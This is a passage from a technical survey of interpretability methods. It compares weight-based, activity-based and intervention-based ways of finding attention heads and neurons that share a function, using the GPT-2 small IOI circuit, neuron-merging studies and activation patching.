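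To see how the measures differ, suppose an earlier head writes in two perpendicular directions, one ten times as strongly as the other, and a later head reads from two perpendicular directions equally strongly. Any direction that only one head uses is perpendicular to both of the other head's directions.

| Directions the heads share | Composition score | Projection kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.71 | 2 |
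| Only the strong one | 0.70 | 1 |
| Only the weak one | 0.07 | 1 |

The composition score hardly changes when the heads stop sharing the weak direction, while the projection kernel treats both directions equally. It isn't obvious which is better. Wang keeps the strengths because a direction that a head barely writes to may carry little information. But if many heads use the same few strong directions, they may get high composition scores without being specially connected.

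Neither measure accounts for which vectors occur in the stream. The Frobenius norm effectively averages over inputs spread evenly in all directions, but real activity is concentrated in some of them. A strong direction in the weights may therefore matter little if few inputs use it.

### Connected heads and similar heads

Both measures have two uses that are easy to confuse. Comparing one head's output weights with a later head's query, key or value weights shows how strongly the first head can feed the second, which gives an edge of the graph. Comparing the two heads' output weights with each other, or their query weights with each other, shows how alike the heads are, which gives a similarity between nodes.

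Strong edges often connect heads with different functions. For example, a previous-token head feeds an induction head because their functions are complementary. Clustering heads by edge strength therefore tends to find groups that work together, while finding heads with the same role requires a measure of how similar heads are.

Yamagiwa and colleagues tested both uses on the IOI circuit. For edges, they first compared the two measures' rankings of all 9,504 pairs. The rank correlations were 0.89 for query connections, 0.84 for key connections and 0.87 for value connections. Among pairs in the top 3 percent by either measure, the correlations dropped to −0.25, −0.11 and 0.19. Part of this drop comes from the selection, because including pairs that score high on only one measure fills the sample with pairs on which the measures disagree. But a graph usually keeps only its strongest edges,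 and the choice of measure greatly affects which edges those are.

They then checked how often the strongest edges involved the 36 heads they had labelled. They measured this with the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC), which is roughly the average share of correct answers as one goes down the ranking. A quarter of the heads have labels, so a random ranking would score about 0.25.

For similarity, they compared weights of the same type and checked whether pairs from the same class ranked highest. For this test they also reported ROC-AUC, the chance that a random same-class pair ranks above a random other pair. A random ranking would score 0.5. They repeated both tests on two other small language models, BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, using labels from another study.

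| Model | Measure | Edges: PR-AUC | Similarity: PR-AUC | Similarity: ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Projection kernel | 0.395 | 0.047 | 0.809 |
| | Composition score | 0.265 | 0.013 | 0.785 |
| BLOOM-560M | Projection kernel | 0.268 | 0.027 | 0.866 |
| | Composition score | 0.141 | 0.003 | 0.844 |
| Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct | Projection kernel | 0.251 | 0.032 | 0.781 |
| | Composition score | 0.190 | 0.005 | 0.804 |

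The projection kernel did better on edges in all three models, although in GPT-2 small two standard methods for comparing matrices beat it on value connections. Its strongest edges in GPT-2 small include some that experiments had already identified, such as the query connection from an S-Inhibition head (L8H10) to a Name Mover (L9H6). But the connections from Duplicate Token and Induction heads to the keys of the S-Inhibition heads, which experiments had also identified, don't appear even among the 30 strongest of their kind.

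The similarity results are more relevant to finding heads with the same function, but they are mixed. A ROC-AUC of about 0.8 means that heads in the same class tend to have similar weights. But same-class pairs are rare (15 pairs of Induction heads among 10,296 pairs in GPT-2 small), so even a good ranking puts many other pairs above them. With a PR-AUC of 0.047, most of the pairs with the most similar weights are not in the same class. Some of them might still share a function that the IOI task doesn't use, but the IOI labels can't confirm this.

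### Hubs and communities in the head graph

The graph can also be used to guess what an unlabelled head does. In GPT-2 small, L4H7 had unusually many strong connections. For each head and each kind of connection, Yamagiwa and colleagues found the later head it fed most strongly and the earlier head it read from most strongly. L4H7 was most often the top target for value connections and the top source for key connections. They guessed that it attends to its own position and passes on the information there, and its attention patterns confirmed this. Such heads are called identity heads.

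Here a head's position in the graph led to a correct guess about its behaviour. The head's contribution is less clear, because the residual stream would carry the same information to later layers without it. Several heads in early layers have similar attention patterns, and Yamagiwa and colleagues leave open whether L4H7 is special.

Wang used the composition score to build a larger graph that covers every head and neuron, and the matrices that turn tokens into stream vectors and stream vectors into predictions. In GPT-2 small, 55 percent of key connections between heads were more than two standard deviations above chance, and 34 percent were more than two below it. For value connections, 25 percent were above and 65 percent were below. Pairs below chance use directions that overlap less than random ones would, which Wang calls avoidance. In untrained models, only 2 to 3 percent of connections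 were that far from chance on either side, so training produces both patterns. In two Pythia models, strong connections appeared within the first thousand steps of training, and avoidance later.

Keeping every edge above chance would leave nearly half of the 28,512 possible edges. Wang instead compared each edge with others of the same kind that span the same number of layers, and kept the 1,051 that stood out. L4H11, the previous-token head in the *Talking Heads* example, was the strongest key source for every induction head. Despite the objections to it, the composition score can therefore find the connection between previous-token and induction heads in a full-sized model.

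The selected edges were also slightly longer than average, spanning a median of five layers compared with four for all possible edges. Wang takes this as evidence that heads in distant layers communicate, as Elhage and colleagues had predicted. Yamagiwa and colleagues also saw long edges in their own graph of composition scores, but thought these edges made the flow of information between layers harder to see.

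Wang then ran a community detection algorithm on the graph and found five communities. One of them, with 30 heads, contains all five induction heads and two of the three Name Movers. Fixing the outputs of all 30 heads at their average values removed 94.7 percent of the model's ability to copy from a repeated sequence of random tokens. Doing the same to random sets of heads, matched by size and layer, typically removed 1.9 percent. The five induction heads alone accounted for 60.8 percent.

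The community contains most of what the model needs for this kind of copying, but its members may do different jobs. Wang suggests that the other 25 heads include backups. Some might instead supply information that the induction heads need, as a previous-token head does. Removing the whole group can't distinguish these possibilities, because it would reduce copying in either case.

### Comparing heads by their connections

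To get roles from such a graph, we can compare heads by their whole pattern of connections. In GPT-2 small, each head has 132 possible partners in other layers and three kinds of connection to each, so 396 scores describe its position. If $c^t_{ij}$ is the score from head $i$ to head $j$ for connection type $t$ (query, key or value), the similarity of heads $i$ and $j$ is

$$S(i,j) = \sum_t \left( \sum_m c^t_{im}\, c^t_{jm} + \sum_k c^t_{ki}\, c^t_{kj} \right)$$

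This is the one-step neighbourhood pattern similarity from earlier, with the three kinds of edge kept separate. The first inner sum compares the heads' targets, and the second compares their sources. A clustering algorithm can then use the similarities to group the heads into roles.

In a plain layered network, neurons in different layers always had a similarity of zero under this method. Attention heads in different layers can have a nonzero similarity, because the residual stream carries a head's output to every later layer. A head in layer 5 and one in layer 7 share 60 possible sources (the heads in layers 0 to 4) and 48 possible targets (those in layers 8 to 11). Only a head in the first layer and one in the last share none.

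The scores need some preparation, though, because they are all positive and many are of similar size, which makes even unrelated heads look alike. For example, if two heads have independent scores with the same average and a standard deviation a quarter of that average, their cosine similarity is about 0.94 out of 1. Subtracting the typical score for each kind of connection and distance between layers would remove most of this baseline similarity. Wang's method of selecting edges already calculates such differences, and keeping the negative ones would also preserve the information about avoidance.

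*Transformer Connectomics* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to this approach. It builds a graph of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B and compares heads in the same layer by their incoming scores. For query connections, the average cosine similarity was 0.981 between heads that share key and value weights and 0.958 between heads that don't. The difference is far larger than expected by chance, but both values are close to 1. One likely reason is that Li and colleagues don't divide their scores by the sizes of the matrices. Earlier heads with large output weights therefore have high scores with every later head, which makes the later heads' incoming scores look similar.

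Li and colleagues report groups of heads based on activity, not on these lists. Wang clusters heads by their edges, and Yamagiwa and colleagues compare the weights of two heads directly. None of them extracts roles from the connections and checks those roles against the IOI classes, so it is unclear how well the method would recover those classes. The test would take little compute, since Wang's entire graph of GPT-2 small can be computed in 15 seconds.

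A test of this kind should include the model's output as a node, because Name Movers write mainly to the output and heads in the last layer have no later heads to write to. Even then, the method would compare individual sources and targets, not their roles, so it could put two copying heads in different groups because they are connected to different heads.

### Reading a head's operation through the vocabulary

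Another approach skips the graph and reads what a head does from its own weights. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, present a method called MAPS, which describes a head by how it maps one token to another. For each head, they calculate

$$M = E\,W_{VO}\,U$$

where $E$ has a row for each token's input vector, $U$ has a column for each token's output direction, and $W_{VO}$ is the output-value matrix written for row vectors. The entry for tokens $s$ and $t$ estimates how much the head raises the score of $t$ when it attends to $s$.

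To test for a particular operation, such as naming a country's capital, they collect a set $D_R$ of example pairs, such as France and Paris. The head's score is the share of pairs in which the second token is among the $k$ highest entries in the first token's row:

$$\phi_R(M) = \frac{1}{|D_R|}\sum_{(s,t)\in D_R} \mathbb{1}\left[t \in \mathrm{top}_k(m_s)\right]$$

Here $m_s$ is the row for $s$, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For most operations and models, $k$ is 10. A head counts as performing the operation if its score is at least 15 percent. Two heads then share a function if they perform the same operation, whatever they are connected to. Reversing the signs in $M$ tests whether a head suppresses the target token instead, so MAPS can separate Name Movers from Negative Name Movers.

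Elhelo and Geva applied this to 20 operations in six models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the scores usually agreed well with what the heads wrote when the model ran. The correlation was 0.95 for copying names and 0.85 for naming capitals, but only 0.36 for giving a word's last letter when the head could attend to the whole prompt. In Pythia 12B, removing the heads that MAPS had linked to capitals cut accuracy at naming capitals from 97 percent to zero but hardly changed accuracy on other tasks. Removing random heads left accuracy at naming capitals at 95 percent. For most operations, removing the relevant heads reduced accuracy less than it did for capitals, but still more than removing random heads did.

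In GPT-2 small, MAPS identified all the known Name Movers and Negative Name Movers, along with 25 other heads that perform similar operations. Some of these may be useful on other tasks. The threshold is 15 percent, so a head can qualify even if it fails on most names, and the 25 may not all be Name Movers in the usual sense.

Many heads also perform more than one operation. Elhelo and Geva sorted the operations into algorithmic, factual, linguistic and translation categories. Of the heads that performed any of these operations, 38 percent in GPT-2 xl and 11 percent in Llama-3.1-70B performed operations from more than one category.

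Elhelo and Geva also looked for operations beyond the 20 they had chosen in advance. They found the tokens that each head changes most, listed the top outputs for each token, and asked the language model GPT-4o to describe any pattern. It found one for 62 percent of the heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. Human judges agreed with GPT-4o about whether a pattern existed in 80 percent of the cases they checked.

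However, patterns in vocabulary can be misleading. Yamagiwa and colleagues used a different method to find the tokens most closely associated with each head's output weights, and many of the top tokens for L10H6 were about politics. But L10H6 is a Backup Name Mover in the IOI circuit, and they couldn't establish whether the head makes political words more likely.

MAPS can describe only operations that map single tokens to single tokens, and it finds fewer of them in early layers, where heads may not yet work with representations close to output words. It also ignores the query-key matrix, so it shows what a head would output for a token but not when the head attends to that token. Induction heads and Name Movers both copy the token they attend to and differ mainly in how they select it. MAPS could therefore group them together, while comparing their query and key connections might separate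 them.

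## Grouping components by their activity, and how the result compares with wiring

Weights determine what a component would do with any input, but a network receives only a tiny share of the possible inputs, because random pixels almost never form a digit and random tokens almost never form a sentence. Many researchers therefore define a component's function as what it does on realistic inputs. They run the network on a sample of data, record each component's activity, and group components with similar activity.

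Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) support this view in *Clustering units in neural networks*. They argue that connections matter only insofar as they support distinct functions, and that even distinct functions often have to share information. In a cluttered scene, for example, knowing what an object is helps to locate it, and vice versa. Neurons with different functions may therefore be closely connected.

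Chau, Křetínský and Mohr (2023), in *Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks*, call a neuron's incoming weights its syntax and its outputs on a sample of inputs its semantics. For inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the semantics of neuron $i$ is the list

$$\mathbf{z}_i = \big(z_i(x_1),\ z_i(x_2),\ \dots,\ z_i(x_N)\big)$$

We can compare two such lists by their correlation, which is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion, −1 if one falls in exact proportion as the other rises, and near 0 if they have no linear relation.

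Early work used simple versions of this idea. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark et al., 2019) grouped the attention heads of BERT, a Google language model, by their attention patterns. DeepAbstract (2020), a method for shrinking networks before verification, applies k-means to the lists of neuron outputs. This standard algorithm sorts the lists into a chosen number of clusters, each centred on an average. DeepAbstract then keeps one neuron from each cluster to stand in for the rest.

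### Why weights and activity can disagree

Suppose one neuron receives only input $x_1$ and another receives only $x_2$, each with weight 1. Their incoming weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have a cosine similarity of 0. But if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal in all the data, as neighbouring pixels nearly are in many images, the two neurons always have the same activity. Bisimulation would match them only if we first used the data to group the two inputs.

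Neurons with nearly identical weights can also behave differently. Take two ReLU neurons with zero bias and weights (10, −9.9) and (9.9, −10). Their cosine similarity is 0.99995, so comparing weights would class them as near-duplicates. But on the input (1, 1), the first outputs 0.1, while the second has a weighted sum of −0.1 and outputs zero. If the two inputs are always equal and positive, the first neuron is always active and the second never is. On the input (1, 0), they output 10 and 9.9, so their activity would be nearly the same on data where the inputs vary independently.

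A short formula covers both examples. Let $t_i = \mathbf{w}_i^\top \mathbf{x} + b_i$ be the total that neuron $i$ receives before its activation function, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the inputs, which records how much each one varies and how they vary together. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(t_i, t_j) = \mathbf{w}_i^\top\, \Sigma\, \mathbf{w}_j$$

If the inputs are uncorrelated and vary equally, $\Sigma$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, and the covariance is proportional to the inner product of the weights. Comparing neurons by activity then agrees with comparing them by incoming weights, at least before the activation function. If the two inputs are always equal and have variance 1, every entry of $\Sigma$ is 1. The totals of the first pair of neurons then have a correlation of 1, and those of the second pair have a correlation of −1, the reverse of what we would expect from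 their weights.

Neighbourhood pattern similarity has the same form. Its incoming part is $\mathbf{w}_i^\top (I + \beta^2 S_k)\, \mathbf{w}_j$, where $S_k$ estimates, from weights alone, how similar the sending neurons are. Using activity amounts to replacing this estimate with a measurement.

### Merging neurons by weights or by activity

One way to compare the two views is to merge neurons according to each and see how much accuracy the network keeps. Chau and colleagues did this for image classifiers, and also changed how neurons are merged. Instead of replacing a neuron with one similar neuron, they replace it with a weighted combination of several neurons in its layer:

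$$z_i(x) \approx \sum_{j \in B} \alpha_{ij}\, z_j(x)$$

$B$ is the set of neurons to keep. To remove neuron $i$, the method multiplies its outgoing weights by a coefficient $\alpha_{ij}$ for each neuron $j$ in $B$ and adds the result to $j$'s outgoing weights. For example, if the removed neuron has outgoing weights (1, 2), and a kept neuron has outgoing weights (−1, 3) and a coefficient of 0.5, the kept neuron's new weights are (−1, 3) + 0.5 × (1, 2) = (−0.5, 4).

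Finding the best set $B$ is NP-complete, so as a shortcut the method keeps the neurons whose activity varies most. Least squares then gives the coefficients. On a network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons, the shortcut took about one second, while a step-by-step search took 47 seconds and was usually slightly more accurate.

Using combinations of neurons, we can find redundancy that pairwise comparison misses. A neuron whose output is always twice another's has a coefficient of 2. In the earlier example, where a layer outputs $x$, $y$ and $x + y$, the third neuron is the sum of the other two, so we can replace it with them, each with a coefficient of 1. Both neurons in the next layer then have incoming weights (1, 1), so bisimulation can now match them.

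In four-layer networks with at least 400 neurons per layer, trained on handwritten digits, the method removed 80 percent of the neurons without a significant loss of accuracy. Merging by bisimulation could remove only 55 percent. The two methods differ both in their evidence (activity or weights) and in what replaces a removed neuron (a combination of neurons or a single neuron). Chau and colleagues tested these differences separately on a network with five layers of 100 neurons. Both activity methods, including DeepAbstract with its single representatives, kept more accuracy than both weight methods, so the advantage of activity doesn't depend on combinations. Among the weight methods, combinations did better than single representatives only when many neurons were removed, and did worse otherwise.

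The weight method in this comparison was fairly weak, though. It measures the distance between two neurons by the largest difference between their corresponding incoming weights or their biases. It doesn't rescale neurons first, add up weights from equal sources, or use outgoing weights.

The best results also don't include groups of neurons. Each removed neuron has a list of coefficients, and a kept neuron can help replace many others, so Chau and colleagues say that a kept neuron, or representative, can have many roles. This helps with compression, but someone who wants to know which neurons do the same job would still have to decide how large a coefficient must be to count.

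A more recent experiment partly contradicts theirs. Kuniya and Ohkubo (2026), in *Neuron merging via inverse-activation regression for post-training compression of sigmoid neural networks*, treat merging as two steps. The first sorts neurons into clusters, and the second calculates the weights of the neuron that replaces each cluster. Each step can use either weights or activity, and they tested all four combinations on ten networks with layers of 1,024 neurons, again trained on handwritten digits. The networks used the sigmoid activation function, $\sigma(t) = 1/(1 + e^{-t})$, which turns any total into a number between 0 and 1.

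For the second step, the activity method first calculates what the merged neuron should output on each image, as a weighted average $\bar{z}$ of the cluster's outputs. The sigmoid has an inverse, so this target can be turned back into the total that the neuron would have to receive:

$$\ln\frac{\bar{z}}{1 - \bar{z}} \approx \tilde{\mathbf{w}}^\top \mathbf{z}_{\text{prev}} + \tilde{b}$$

Here $\mathbf{z}_{\text{prev}}$ is the previous layer's activity. The right side is linear in the unknown weights $\tilde{\mathbf{w}}$ and bias $\tilde{b}$, so ordinary least squares can find them. ReLU has no inverse, so ReLU networks would need a different method for this step.

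Clustering by weights and rebuilding by activity gave the highest average accuracy. When few neurons remained, clustering by weights beat clustering by activity. The trend was the same on pictures of clothing, but the differences were smaller. Kuniya and Ohkubo suggest that activity on a sample contains only part of the information about a neuron, while the weights summarize that information.

Another explanation is that the newer study's weight clusters used different information. The researchers described each neuron by its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights, and they included the outgoing weights because preliminary tests had shown that they helped. Chau and colleagues compared only incoming weights. A neuron's activity on a set of images also contains no information about how later layers use that neuron. The advantage of weights in the newer study may therefore come from the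 outgoing weights. Clustering by incoming weights alone would test this, but the published comparison doesn't include it.

### What drives a neuron and what it affects

Lange and colleagues studied this difference between inputs and effects. They trained 270 small digit classifiers, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and kept the 249 that reached at least 80 percent accuracy. In every layer, they used several measures of similarity to compare each pair of neurons, then clustered the neurons separately by each measure.

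Two of the measures are upstream, meaning that they compare what drives the neurons. One is the covariance of the neurons' activity across images, and the other compares how sensitive they are to small changes in each pixel. The other two are downstream and compare what the neurons affect. One of these uses the ten output scores $y_1, \dots, y_{10}$:

$$S^{\text{out}}_{ij} = \frac{1}{K}\left|\sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_m \frac{\partial y_m}{\partial h_i}\, \frac{\partial y_m}{\partial h_j}\right|$$

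The derivative $\partial y_m / \partial h_i$ is the change in score $m$ per unit of change in the activity $h_i$, and the outer sum runs over $K$ images. Two neurons are similar if small changes in them affect the same scores in the same proportions. The last measure is how much the effect of one neuron on the network's error depends on the other neuron's activity. Each measure also had a version that corrects for differences in scale, which made eight in total.

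The researchers had expected all eight to give broadly consistent results. Clusters agreed well within the upstream family and within the downstream family, but agreed little between the two families. Two neurons can respond to the same strokes of a digit while one mainly raises the score for "3" and the other the score for "8". The disagreement was already present in 500 untrained networks and was slightly smaller after training, so training did not cause it.

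All the measures generally depend on data, but in the last hidden layer $S^{\text{out}}_{ij}$ depends only on the weights. The output scores are weighted sums of that layer's activity, so $\partial y_m / \partial h_i$ is the outgoing weight $w_{im}$, and $S^{\text{out}}_{ij}$ is the absolute value of $\sum_m w_{im}w_{jm}$. This sum is the second half of the one-step neighbourhood pattern similarity, so the disagreement between the two families is another reason to keep the two halves of that similarity separate.

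Taking absolute values also removes the signs, so two neurons count as similar even if one raises a score and the other lowers it, or if their activity moves in opposite directions.

Dropout, which switches off a random set of neurons at each training step, made the clusters much sharper in the same experiments. Lange and colleagues had predicted that it would spread each function over many neurons and blur the clusters. The number of clusters hardly changed, but the neurons within each one became more like copies of one another, probably because a copy can supply the missing information when a neuron is switched off. The similarity was clearest in upstream measures, so the neurons in a cluster are alike mainly in what they respond to.

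### Activity graphs of attention heads

Recent studies apply the same approach to attention heads. They treat each head as a node and weight the edge between two heads by how similar their activity is. These edges have no direction, and unlike in a wiring graph, a strong edge means that two heads behave alike on the data, whether or not either one reads what the other writes.

A head outputs a whole vector at each position, so researchers must first decide what to record. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Looking Inside LLMs*, use the query vectors, which help determine what a head attends to. They average each head's query vectors over the model's answer to a question, repeat this for many questions, and measure how strongly the results for each pair of heads are correlated. They then build a graph by connecting the most strongly correlated pairs. They found that models with better scores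 on a reasoning benchmark had graphs with tighter clusters and shorter paths, relative to random graphs with the same number of edges at each node. The comparison covers six models from two families, plus training checkpoints of a seventh. Larger and longer-trained models tend to reason better, so the graph's shape may just reflect size and training.

Their results on individual heads are more relevant here. They divided the graph of Llama-3.2-3B into communities and estimated each head's importance from how a slight change in the strength of its output affects the model's error. Of the most important quarter of heads, 89 percent had edges concentrated in a few communities, compared with 37 percent of the rest. Important heads were also about twice as likely to have an unusually large share of their edge weight inside their own community. If heads in the same community were interchangeable,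 we might expect the opposite, because losing one of them should do little harm. This evidence is indirect, because slightly changing a head's output is not the same as removing the head.

Huang and colleagues then used the communities to decide where to delete weights, sparing heads whose edges stay within one community. This reduced the damage in all six models, by up to 20 percent compared with other ways of distributing the deletions, but most of the benefit came from choosing how much to delete in each layer. In an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with 70 percent of its weights deleted, the full method gave a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 20.1. Perplexity was 10.2 higher when the amount deleted varied only between layers, and 20.0 higher when it varied only between heads.

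Attention heads in vision models also group largely by depth. *Pruning as a Lens* (Książek, Włodarczyk and colleagues, 2026) examined two versions of DINOv2, a transformer from Meta that splits images into small patches and uses a special token to collect information about the whole image. For each of 50,000 images, the study recorded the largest share of attention that each head gave from this token to any one patch, then clustered the heads by the correlation of these numbers. In the smaller model, the two clusters mostly separated the first eight layers from the last four, but some heads in the last four layers were grouped with early ones. In a plot of the main differences between heads, their average position shifted gradually from one layer to the next.

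The exceptions are interesting because neighbourhood pattern similarity cannot match neurons in different layers of a plain network. But a head's largest share of attention measures only how sharply it focuses. Two heads can be equally selective on every image but attend to different patches, so heads in the same cluster don't necessarily do the same thing.

### Structural and functional connectivity

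Li and colleagues make the most direct comparison of wiring and activity in attention heads, using a method and terms from brain research. Neuroscientists call the nerve fibres between brain regions structural connectivity, and the correlation between the regions' activity functional connectivity. Li and colleagues say they adopt only the statistics and do not claim that transformers work like brains.

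Their structural connectivity is a composition score without the division by matrix size, added up over query, key and value connections. For functional connectivity, they let $o_i(t)$ be the vector that head $i$ adds to the residual stream at token $t$, and record only its length:

$$x_i(t) = \lVert o_i(t) \rVert, \qquad \mathrm{FC}_{ij} = \mathrm{corr}_t(x_i, x_j)$$

Two heads are functionally connected if they write strongly at the same tokens. A second version, which Li and colleagues prefer, first removes the part of each head's signal that is predictable from the length of the residual stream vector. All heads in a layer read the same stream, so without this correction they can appear related just because a token has a long vector. Neither version uses the direction of what a head writes, so two heads that write opposite vectors at the same tokens have a correlation near 1.

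Li and colleagues first tested whether these measures could detect a known feature of Llama-3.1-8B. Each of its 32 layers has 32 heads in groups of four, and each group shares its key and value weights. Before collecting any data, they predicted that heads in the same group would be more alike in both wiring and activity. The incoming scores of heads in a group had a cosine similarity of 0.997 for key connections and 0.995 for value connections, which the shared weights practically guarantee. When they ran the model on 50,000 tokens of text, the average absolute correlation in activity was 0.36 within groups and 0.18 between groups in the same layer.

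They also ran a community detection algorithm on the positive correlations. In an average group, 79.5 percent of the heads were in the same community, compared with 68.5 percent when they shuffled the groups within each layer. All these differences were far larger than chance would produce, and depth can't explain them, since every comparison was between heads in the same layer. The differences show that shared weights make activity more similar. The heads in a group may still do different jobs, because each has its own query and output weights.

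The second test used the IOI circuit. Li and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 tokens of ordinary text, with no IOI task involved, and divided its 144 heads into communities by activity. They then checked how well the communities of the 26 IOI heads matched the seven published classes. Their main measure was normalised mutual information:

$$\mathrm{NMI} = \frac{2\,I(C; Y)}{H(C) + H(Y)}$$

$H(C)$ and $H(Y)$ measure how varied the communities and classes are, and $I(C;Y)$ measures how much knowing a head's community tells us about its class. The result is 1 if communities and classes match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. A second measure, purity, is the share of heads that are in the most common community of their class.

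| | Mutual information | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model, simple correlation | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Trained model, corrected correlation | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Same architecture with random weights | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Trained model, shuffled class labels | about 0.17 | about 0.66 |

The shuffled labels are the more useful baseline for mutual information because, with only 26 heads and seven classes, some agreement arises by chance. A fair estimate of the improvement is from 0.17 to about 0.4. Purity is less informative because it would be 1 if all the heads were in one community, even though that grouping would not distinguish the classes.

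### Whether depth explains the match

The IOI classes follow the order of the layers. Counting from zero, the Previous Token and Duplicate Token heads are in layers 0 to 4, the Induction heads in layers 5 and 6, the S-Inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8, and the three kinds of Name Mover in layers 9 to 11. Li and colleagues report strong correlations within layers in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, so activity also depends on depth. Communities that reflected only depth would therefore partly match the classes.

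We calculate that grouping the 26 heads by depth alone gives a normalised mutual information of 0.43 when the layers are split into halves and 0.57 when they are split into thirds. Both values are higher than those for the activity communities, and neither grouping requires running the model.

So the match is real, but it isn't yet evidence that activity reveals anything about the classes beyond depth. The comparison with shuffled labels doesn't rule out depth as the explanation, because shuffling across layers also breaks the link between class and depth. Li and colleagues could test this by shuffling labels within each layer, as they did for Llama. In GPT-2 small, only layers 9 to 11 contain IOI heads of more than one class, so the test would depend on whether the communities separate Name Movers, Negative Name Movers and Backup Name Movers. The length of a head's output vector seems unlikely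 to separate the first two, whose outputs differ mainly in direction.

Communities in an activity graph are closer to roles than communities in a wiring graph, since an edge already means that two heads behave alike in some respect, but they aren't roles either. Heads with different roles can be active at the same tokens because they work together. On IOI sentences, for example, S-Inhibition heads and Name Movers both act at the last word. Heads with the same role can also be active at different tokens. A head that copies names and one that copies variable names in computer code might rarely write strongly at the same token, so a community detection algorithm would probably not group them. A feature-based method such as RolX might group them if each has similar relations to its own partners. None of the head studies extracts roles from an activity graph this way.

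### How closely wiring predicts activity

Li and colleagues also measured how well wiring predicts activity by calculating the correlation between structural and functional connectivity across pairs of an earlier and a later head. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation was 0.17 in the first third of the layers, 0.10 in the middle third and 0.01 in the last. In Pythia-160M, it fell from 0.40 in the first third to −0.07 in the last. In GPT-2 small, which has the same number of layers and heads as Pythia-160M, it was strongest in the middle and last thirds, at 0.20 in each. With all pairs pooled, the correlations for the three models were 0.08, 0.00 and −0.03.

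These relationships are weak, since even a correlation of 0.40 means that one measure accounts for only 16 percent of the variation in the other. The differences between GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M suggest that the relationship depends on training, although the two models also represent positions differently.

Grouping heads by wiring and grouping them by activity could give similar results. The structural measure scores connections and the functional measure scores similarity, so a difference between the two measures doesn't show that the groupings differ. To compare the groupings, we would need to measure similarity in both cases, for example by correlating the similarity of two heads' connection patterns with the similarity of their activity.

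Neurons inside transformers show a clearer link between wiring and activity. Wang compared the direction each neuron in GPT-2 small writes to the residual stream with the direction each later neuron reads from it. Chance would produce about 14 pairs with a cosine of at least 0.2, ignoring sign, but the model has 140,927. For pairs with a cosine of at least 0.5, the median absolute correlation between the two neurons' activity on ordinary text was 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. This makes sense because a neuron reads in only one direction, and an earlier neuron that writes in that direction drives it. As with heads, though, neurons that feed each other may have different functions.

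The two approaches also differ in how their groups spread across layers. Each of the five communities that Wang found in the wiring of GPT-2 small spans at least eight of the twelve layers, while the activity clusters in vision models mostly contain components at similar depths. Part of this difference comes from the methods, because heads in the same layer have no edges to one another in a wiring graph, but in an activity graph they share an input that makes them look alike.

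### Dependence on the chosen inputs

Those who prefer wiring reply that activity describes a network only on the inputs someone chose. Wang writes that a map of the weights shows "the channels the weights permit", regardless of the input. A head that matters only for legal documents or Finnish text may appear inactive in a sample that contains neither. A head can also perform different functions on different inputs, as one of the Negative Name Movers in GPT-2 small does, and its activity on a mixed sample would combine them.

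Chau and colleagues accept part of this objection, although they prefer to group components by activity. They say that weights can give guarantees for every input, while their own method relies on later inputs being similar to the sample. They checked this on a digit classifier after removing 30 percent of its neurons. For each replaced neuron, they compared the errors on new images with the largest error on the sample. A few of the new errors exceeded that maximum, but typical ones were far below it.

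Small changes in the weights can also disturb the measurements. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) warns that a neuron's activity statistics can fluctuate when inputs lie near the boundary at which it starts to fire, and that they depend on the choice and size of the dataset. For example, the neuron with weights (10, −9.9) fires on the input (1, 1), but it would not if its first weight fell by just over 1 percent, to 9.89.

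The choice of inputs seems to matter more when the inputs are unusual. Huang and colleagues built activity graphs of Llama-3.2-3B from three sets of questions, on mathematics, science and general knowledge. When they used each graph to guide the deletion of 70 percent of the model's weights, the perplexity was between 49 and 51, compared with 71 without a graph. Książek and colleagues found that their clusters changed only slightly when they switched to another set of photographs. But when Kuniya and Ohkubo replaced images of digits with random numbers, clustering by activity became much worse. Random inputs still worked well for calculating the weights of the merged neurons, which only requires imitating a known output.

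The guarantee that comes with weights applies only to exact matches, and the trained classifiers that Boldi and colleagues compressed had none. Once we allow approximate matches, comparing weights also involves a choice of inputs. An inner product of incoming weights treats all inputs as uncorrelated and equally variable, which real pixels and activity are not.

For neurons, the covariance formula offers a compromise: we keep the weights but estimate $\Sigma$ from a broad sample of data, so that differences between weights count in proportion to how much their inputs vary. We can recalculate the similarities for another kind of input by changing only $\Sigma$. If two neurons stay similar under several realistic choices of $\Sigma$, their similarity is less likely to be an accident of the sample.

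## Judging shared function by intervention

Two attention heads can have similar weights, or be active at the same words, and still push the answer in opposite directions. Some researchers therefore don't accept either similarity as proof of a shared function, and say two components do the same job only if one can replace the other without changing the result. *Effective Does Not Mean Useful* (2026) applies this standard to a transformer's states, counting two as equivalent if later layers can use either one, whether or not they look alike.

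The most direct test of shared function would be to put one head in another's place. *Path-Conditioned Attention Mobility* (2026) describes such moves in SegFormer, a transformer that labels the regions of an image. Some heads still did useful work after a move to a nearby layer. Retraining only the moved head was not enough, and retraining it together with the preceding step worked better. In some cases, replacing the preprocessing a head had used in its old layer lowered accuracy by more than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. A failed move therefore doesn't prove that two heads have different functions, because the new layer may supply the input in a form that the moved head can't use.

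Most experiments avoid this problem by leaving every component in place and changing only its activity.

### Activation patching

The basic experiment is activation patching. To test one head on the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", we proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on a sentence with the same structure but three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Kate gave a drink to", and save the head's output.
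2. Run the model on the original sentence, but replace the head's output with the saved one.
3. Let all later components recompute their outputs, and measure how far the score of "Mary" is still above the score of "John".

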